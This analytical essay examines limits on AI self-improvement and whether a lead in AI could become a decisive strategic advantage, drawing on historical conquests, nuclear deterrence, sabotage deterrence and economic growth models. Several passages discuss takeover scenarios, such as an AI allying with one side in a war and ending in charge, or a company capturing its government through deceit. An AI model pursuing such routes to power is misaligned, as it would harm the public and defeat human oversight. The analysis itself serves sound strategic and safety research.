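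The impossibility proof applies to a procedure that must be right about every possible program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, would miss any improvement it couldn't prove. Real developers accept changes without such proof. The developers of the chess engine Stockfish, for example, accept a change after enough test games, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. The impossibility proof also doesn't apply to an AI that tests changes by experiment and accepts occasional mistakes.

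Zhang and colleagues also propose that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can read and simulate an adequate description of itself, and they doubt that current language models can do this. But this condition applies to a system that modifies itself completely and without help. A company could use AI to train a better successor from scratch, even if neither model understood its own inner workings.

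### Limits from information theory

Information theory offers a stricter limit on an AI cut off from the world. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D the data an AI has, and Y whatever it concludes from them. The data-processing inequality is

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I(M; Y) is the number of bits of information that Y gives about M. However long the AI thinks, it can't extract more information about the world than its data contain. The theorem assumes that nothing else connects the AI to M. A new experiment adds to D, and so raises the limit.

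This limit may be a long way off even without experiments. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the example of a single mark hidden in a list of 1,024 places. Finding the mark provides 10 bits of information. A learner with time to check only half the places gets 5.5 bits on average, and would get more from the same list by checking more places. The AI-written proofs of 2026 are a practical example, as they required new reasoning but no new observations of the world.

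Zenil's own result is about AI trained only to imitate its predecessor. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to each possible output, and R those of its successor. The successor's average error in training is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term depends only on the old model. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are identical, so under pure imitation the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

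When training data is finite, imitation makes models worse. Suppose that each generation reproduces the frequencies found in N random outputs from the last one. The diversity of outputs, measured by the chance that two random outputs differ, then shrinks by a fraction of 1/N per generation on average, until eventually every output is the same. Half the diversity is gone after about 690 generations with 1,000 samples per generation, and after about 70 with 100 samples.

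This holds only when each generation learns from nothing else, and a little outside information can be enough to prevent it. In a simplified model without sampling error, outside data might make up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on. By the 99th update the outside share is only 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of the original error has gone. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, more than half of the error remains, however many updates follow.

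Zenil and colleagues accept that the outside signal can come from experiments, proof checkers, running code or the rules of a game, as well as from human writing, so their proof clearly doesn't apply to an AI that runs experiments. They call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem" and say that current systems such as Fable and Astra are no longer purely statistical models. Their title declares the singularity "not near", but the proof rules out a kind of self-improvement that AI companies don't rely on.

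Experience fits the narrower thesis. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which a model rewarded itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its performance improved at first but suddenly collapsed with prolonged training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best when there is a reliable check on the results, such as a formal proof checker, and worst when a model judges itself. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed standard. In an open-ended takeoff, AI would also have to improve the standards, and it is unclear what would keep them sound.

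### What experiments cost in time

An AI that runs experiments is not bound by the information limits, but it has to wait for each result. Luuk (2026) derives a limit from this wait in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In the model, a researcher picks the most productive idea to test with probability b and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share s of the ideas are productive. The chance of a productive test is b + (1 − b)s. Since every test takes the same time, a better researcher is faster than a worse one only by the ratio of their chances.

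A perfect researcher is 1.8 times as fast as one whose b is 0.1 if half the ideas are productive, and 9.2 times as fast if one in a hundred is. The ratio can never exceed 10.

The derivation is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Nobody in the model can think of a better idea than those in the pool or invent a quicker test, and these are two of the main things people expect a superhuman researcher to do. The limit also depends on how good people already are, which nobody has measured. If their b is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit is 100 instead of 10. Luuk accepts that the constraint is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are quick. In his simulations, a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

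### A physical bound on computation

Physics provides a bound that doesn't depend on any model of research. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

kT × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which could therefore pay for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

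One might compare this with estimates of the computing needed to match a brain. Hans Moravec estimated about 10^14 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, found that most methods gave between 10^13 and 10^17, and thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. Even the highest of these figures is 70,000 times smaller than 7 × 10^21, which seems to leave that much room for improvement.

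But those estimates can't be compared directly with the bound, because they are in arithmetic operations and the bound is in bit erasures. A chip that multiplies two numbers discards many intermediate results, and how many bits it erases depends on its design and the numbers' precision. The table shows how many human brains a perfect 20-watt computer could match under different assumptions.

| Operations a second to match one brain | 10 erasures per operation | 1,000 erasures | 100,000 erasures |
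|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 70 million | 700,000 | 7,000 |
| 10^15 | 700,000 | 7,000 | 70 |
| 10^17 | 7,000 | 70 | 0.7 |

The answers range from slightly less than one brain to 70 million. All of this uncertainty comes from converting the bound into a number of brains, since the bound itself is as certain as anything in physics.

The bound also doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything, which is possible in principle. Even with erasure, a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so AI could far exceed one person's thinking even if its chips were no more efficient than neurons. Better algorithms can also get more useful thought out of the same number of erasures, and a software explosion would consist of this kind of progress.

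Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, and most of the cases in the table support his view. That removes one objection to an intelligence explosion but isn't evidence for one, because room for improvement doesn't show that research can achieve it. The dispute is largely about whether AI will make two or three tenfold gains quickly. A limit could settle that only if it were closer than those gains, and in six of the table's nine cases it is further away.

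## How far a lead in AI becomes a lead in power: historical cases and nuclear deterrence

A company or country that leads when AI progress speeds up gains power over others only if it can turn better AI into weapons, wealth or influence before the others catch up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor may be a government, a company or an AI, and it may choose not to use the advantage.

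Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage is easiest to picture with a sudden takeoff, in which one project leaves all others behind within days. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slow takeoff could also produce one. He accepted Christiano's view that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of a single project gaining such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

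He starts from the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had a 400-point Elo advantage over the entire world of 1910, or odds of about ten to one. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all its rivals. But if history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much, and technology companies often have leads that long. A company can also keep a secret for a year more easily than a country can keep one for 30. Britain, for example, tried and failed to keep its early industrial machines from going abroad.

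Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and some of his examples also support the other side. He points out that steam and iron made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But France's lead in the new ships did not last long. It launched the first ocean-going ironclad in November 1859, and Britain launched a larger one 13 months later.

### The arithmetic of a lead

The value of a lead in time depends on the pace of progress:

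lead in years of ordinary progress = pace × lead in calendar years

At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead equals five years of normal progress, and at a hundred times it equals 50. (Kokotajlo's article mistakenly gives 15 to 150 years.) By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as normal, far more than the doubling METR found at Anthropic.

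The gap also takes time to widen. Suppose the leader jumps to ten times the normal pace on 1 January, and a rival six months behind makes the same jump on 1 July. The gap is half a year of ordinary progress in January, 2.75 years at the start of April and five years in July, then stays constant. Anyone who responds in the first few weeks faces a much smaller gap than the formula gives.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem with his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If each company uses only its own discoveries, the rival follows the leader's path six months later. He compares them to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between the cars grows, but the second still passes each point a fixed time after the first. If most progress comes from discoveries that everybody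 shares, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The rival also moves much faster, so it needs less time to cover the distance between them.

The table applies this to a leader at ten times the normal pace whose rival rediscovers each private idea six months later.

| Share of progress the leader keeps private | Gap in ordinary progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
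|---|---|---|
| All | 5 years | 6 months |
| Half | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| A tenth | 6 months | 18 days |

Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument had been wrong, and that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely research is spread. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage. On the table's assumptions, its lead would be only a year and a half, so his guess is right only if the lead grows in other ways, for example because the leader attracts the best staff and the most investment.

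### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let outsiders measure how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with the best closed models on one index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

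The lag in hacking ability, which is closer to military power, seems to be somewhat longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is at the upper end of that range. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

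Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts a lag into a difference in ability. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models on METR's time horizon. Since the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the horizon doubled ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks 256 times as long.

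Followers keep up partly by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods of distilling American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

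A follower can distil only a model it has access to. All these lags compare models that companies have released, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader kept its best model for its own research, it would give up the revenue from selling that model, but rivals could no longer train on the model's outputs and outsiders could no longer measure the lag. A lag of three to seven months is therefore good evidence about competition between companies that sell their models, but little evidence about a leader that keeps its best model private.

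### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. Neither American empire had ironworking, which had spread through much of Europe and Asia more than 2,000 years earlier, so the Spaniards' technological lead was about as large as any in history.

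The Spaniards' technological lead was not enough by itself. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, he had roughly 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war over the succession, which may have begun because an epidemic killed the previous ruler.

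Readers argued about the Spanish conquests in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One said that a few hundred men had conquered millions twice, so it could not have been luck. Others answered that disease and hostages explained much of the Spanish success, and that far more than a few hundred people had fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a war between humans and end up in charge afterward.

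That is a fair point about how a small group can win, but it changes what the example is evidence for. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés because they hated the Aztecs, and they did not foresee what Spanish rule would mean for them. An AI or a company could exploit similar divisions with a much smaller technological lead, but even a very large lead might not be enough against united opponents who knew what was coming.

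### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years only the United States had atomic weapons, but it did not come to dominate the world. During that time, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says that people at the time seriously discussed how the United States could use its nuclear monopoly, including by building up its arsenal and threatening a nuclear attack. But the United States had few bombs. Official American figures put the stockpile at 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity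 by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. As one of Grace's readers pointed out, the Soviet Union had already survived enormous losses of land, soldiers and factories in 1941 and 1942.

Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked attack unacceptable. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* infers that whether a lead is a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on the values of whoever holds it. Another of Grace's readers said that an AI with quite different values might accept a gamble that a government would refuse.

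The United States' lead was also shorter than it expected. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Carl Shulman (2011) notes that the Soviet programme benefited from extensive spying on the Manhattan Project. Later countries took much longer. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

If research had gone ten times as fast, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months, until December 1945. If factories had still worked at their actual speed, the United States would have had two bombs by then. Faster research shortens a leader's monopoly on an invention, which leaves less time to build anything with it unless production speeds up too. Software is an exception because a company can copy it immediately, which is one reason to expect that an AI lead would show first in hacking and last in ships and missiles.

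### The Gulf War

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but much of its equipment was perhaps ten to twenty years behind. The Americans had stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and thermal sights that let tank crews see through darkness and dust. After more than five weeks of bombing, the ground war lasted 100 hours. A few hundred coalition soldiers and many thousands of Iraqis died.

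The Gulf War is the precedent that best supports Kokotajlo, since a moderate lead produced an overwhelming victory. However, the coalition had nearly six months to assemble its forces in neighboring Saudi Arabia without interference. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and posting too few lookouts. In his computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis made fewer mistakes or the Americans lacked their best equipment. Similarly, the stronger player's advantage in the chess handicap matches depended on the weaker player's errors.

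The coalition's aims were limited too. The United Nations had authorised the liberation of Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush stopped there, so Saddam Hussein remained in power until 2003. The United States then overthrew him in an invasion that took about three weeks, but its troops fought an insurgency for years afterwards. Controlling a country is much harder than defeating its army, and world domination would require controlling every country.

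| | Size of the lead | Same lead at ten times the pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquests | Over 2,000 years in metalworking | Over 200 years | Two empires fell, with help from disease and local allies |
| Nuclear monopoly | 4 years | 5 months | No domination, with few bombs and little will to use them |
| Gulf War | 10 to 20 years | 1 to 2 years | Quick victory, for a limited aim |

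The third column is only a rough guide, because a lead in AI research is not a lead in everything else. Three cases are also too few to estimate how large a lead has to be, and choosing three others might give a different impression. But in all three, the outcome depended heavily on the opponents' condition or the leader's aims, and the formula for a lead includes neither.

### Whether better AI could undo nuclear deterrence

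Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A country that has them can deter a much stronger enemy even if it has no hope of winning a war. It only needs enough of its weapons to survive a surprise attack and reach their targets, which strategists call a second-strike capability. To dominate a nuclear power by force, the leader in AI would have to destroy, block or disable almost all of that country's weapons.

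An invented example shows how hard it is to eliminate a nuclear deterrent. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten rises to 90 per cent. If one submarine survives with 20 warheads, a defence with an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead has only a 12 per cent chance of stopping them all.

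The chances of finding each submarine might not be independent. If an AI invented a new way to find submarines, the method might find all of them or none. The attacker would then have to be sure that the method worked, and couldn't test it fully without starting the war.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats submarines and mobile missiles as part of a long contest between hiding and finding. Very advanced AI could help the finders by combining data from many sensors and picking out signals that people would miss. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. But the Modern War Institute expects AI to help the hiders as well, through decoys, camouflage and false data, so it thinks a decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise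 at the time.

In 2022 a study group of the American Physical Society expected US defences against even a small number of North Korean missiles to remain unreliable for the next 15 years. Russia has far more missiles and better ways of getting them past a defence. The study group did not consider what superhuman engineers might design, but people or robots would still have to build and deploy any new system, and rivals would probably notice.

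An attacker might also try to prevent retaliation by disabling the systems that detect an attack and carry orders. The American command network alone has more than 250 separate systems, according to the Modern War Institute. Some countries have prepared for the loss of their command systems. British missile submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government. Russia has reportedly kept a partly automatic retaliation system from the Soviet period, and North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. These arrangements discourage a disarming attack but make accidental war more likely. A country that feared a rival's AI might automate more of its own forces.

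Shulman gives the best argument that a lead in AI could overcome these obstacles. He agrees that no single new technology is likely to be decisive. But a rival only months behind in an intelligence explosion might be many generations of technology behind, and he thinks a gap that large is much more likely to let the leader disarm a nuclear power safely. Ord similarly expects self-improvement to widen the leader's advantage over a follower a few months behind, which makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

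Hiding and finding stay balanced only while both sides keep up, so the fact that every past advance met a counter is not enough to dismiss Shulman's argument. The argument does depend on the leader turning designs into working equipment before the rival catches up or acts. A lead of a few months looks far too short for that with today's kinds of weapons and factories, but it might be long enough if robots could build more robots within weeks.

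### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project before they knew whether it would work. The rivals would be in danger whether the state succeeded or lost control of the AI. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading training runs to physically damaging data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think the world is already close to it. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what the data centres are doing.

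*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the proposal, calls overcoming nuclear deterrence "a high bar", though it considers several ways a state with superintelligence might do so. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing their deterrent would give rivals a powerful reason to interfere.

One weakness of the analogy with nuclear weapons is that a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds, so rivals need to know how far the project has got. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet nuclear test on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the result. The Modern War Institute doubts that anything similar will reveal the first superintelligence. In the January-to-July example, a rival that planned to act before the gap was worth three years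 would lose most of its warning time if it took three months to notice the leader's jump.

Software can also survive the loss of a data centre if copies exist elsewhere, and a state whose data centres are attacked may retaliate. Sabotage might therefore only delay a rival, at the risk of war. It could still be a credible threat, since a six-month delay would cancel a six-month lead.

Others with the same fear favour the opposite policy. They want the United States and its allies to develop superintelligence first, so that an authoritarian state cannot. In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that an open race for dominance would provoke the sabotage they describe. Both positions assume that a lead could become decisive. If governments came to believe that it could not, they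 would have less reason to race or to attack.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also become dominant without threatening anyone, by growing until every other economy was tiny beside its own. The research organisation Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that when all countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But suppose AI and robots make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because output can be spent on more AI workers, which produce more output. In Forethought's example, an economy that starts at size Y₀ grows as

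Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to size, so the larger economy also grows faster. The table follows two economies that do not trade or share technology. The larger starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at a rate of 30 per cent a year, and the smaller starts at 20 per cent a year.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
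|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 months | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 36 months | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 39.6 months | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes in the last few months, when the larger economy grows far faster than any real economy has. The model reaches infinity at 40 months, so it has the weakness that Ord found in other singular curves. If growth reached a ceiling soon after the third year, the smaller economy would eventually catch up.

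Because countries that trade grow together, a country with a quarter of world output, as the United States has now, couldn't outgrow the other three quarters if they formed a bloc. Forethought concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. It considers this plausible for the United States, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. AI could shift these shares. Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend on how many AI systems it can run, much as it now depends on labour.

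The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that followers copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. Copying might be harder to prevent after a takeoff. An American company with superhuman AI could sell a lot of advice, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. The company would earn most by having its AI tell, say, German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To stop this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort of this kind, and it is unsure whether any country would make one.

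A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that spying and copying happen at human speed. If so, even a small country with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. Forethought deliberately leaves military responses out of its analysis, but this condition is demanding, because a country on course to reach 98 per cent of world output would give all the others a strong reason to act together while they still could.

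Forethought also thinks it unlikely, but not impossible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If the company had $1 trillion of factories and machines and the rest of the world had $400 trillion, the company's stock would have to double almost nine times to catch up. If its monopoly on the best AI lasted only nine months, the stock would have to double about once a month to catch up in that time. Forethought originally estimated one doubling a year soon after AI reaches human level, and at that rate catching up would take almost nine years. In a later note, it called faster doubling more plausible if a software explosion came first.

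In the reading group, Christiano thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He later agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take control of it through lobbying, activism and deceit. Whether a company could do this depends on how persuasive AI can become over months or years, which trials using short conversations don't measure.

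Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, models when an early economic lead lasts. Two economies compete in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Against this, the follower copies the leader's technology. One route to a lasting lead needs no intelligence explosion. The gap grows if

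β × ρ > c × d

where β is how strongly wider use improves AI, ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use, and c and d are the rates at which gaps in technology and use would otherwise close.

In about a fifth of Sytsma's simulations, the two economies converged again, whether the leader's initial advantage lasted three months or two years. A longer advantage mainly made the other cases more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income ended up a hundred times the follower's in 46 per cent of simulations with the shorter advantage and 62 per cent with the longer one.

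This result depends on the model's assumptions, so it does not mean that a lead has a four-in-five chance of lasting. Sytsma had the technology gap grow or shrink by itself at a rate chosen at random between −0.3 and +0.5 a year. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so Sytsma built into most simulations the assumption that a lead in AI would widen by itself. Those simulations made up 96 per cent of the ones that ended with a hundredfold gap. Sytsma describes the ranges for several inputs as speculative and does not offer the results as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which measurements would matter, such as how fast each country is expanding its use of AI, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its AI improves through use.

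### What engineering analysis and war games can test

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, suggests asking of any supposed route to dominance whether it relies on technology that experts already consider plausible, what materials it needs, how long the leader would have to keep control of the AI, and what could counter it. Where the technology is known, engineers can answer much of this by calculating, for example, how many interceptors a defence would need and how long factories would take to make them. The American officers who did this kind of analysis in 1949 showed that their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb did not amount to a decisive advantage. Governments could repeat such studies with assumed improvements, for example by asking whether a defence would work if AI designed every part twice as well but construction still took the usual time.

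War games can test how people might react. In a large American exercise in 2002, the officer commanding the weaker side sent messages by motorcycle to avoid electronic surveillance and sank much of the more advanced fleet in a surprise attack. This revealed a response the planners had overlooked, though it doesn't show that the same tactics would have worked in a war. A game about AI could give one team a six-month lead and see whether the others noticed, formed an alliance or turned to sabotage. Running it many times with different players would show which reactions were common. But the players would know that no real cities were at risk, and real leaders might decide differently.

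Neither method can predict what an AI will invent. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and nobody studying future wars a year earlier could have put sensible odds on an atomic bomb by 1945. If the work had gone ten times faster, the first test would have come about eight months after the discovery. A game can include an imaginary weapon that finds every submarine, and the organisers may learn something from how the players react, but they have to assume that such a weapon is possible.

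Rivals' choices are uncertain for another reason: they depend partly on what each side expects the other to do. A government could study its own likely response to a foreign lead, but it has reasons to keep the answer secret or exaggerate it, and its next leaders might choose differently. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused the terms, and within four years both had the bomb. Better data on the size of the American lead would not have helped anyone predict that outcome, because both governments already knew that only the United States had the bomb.
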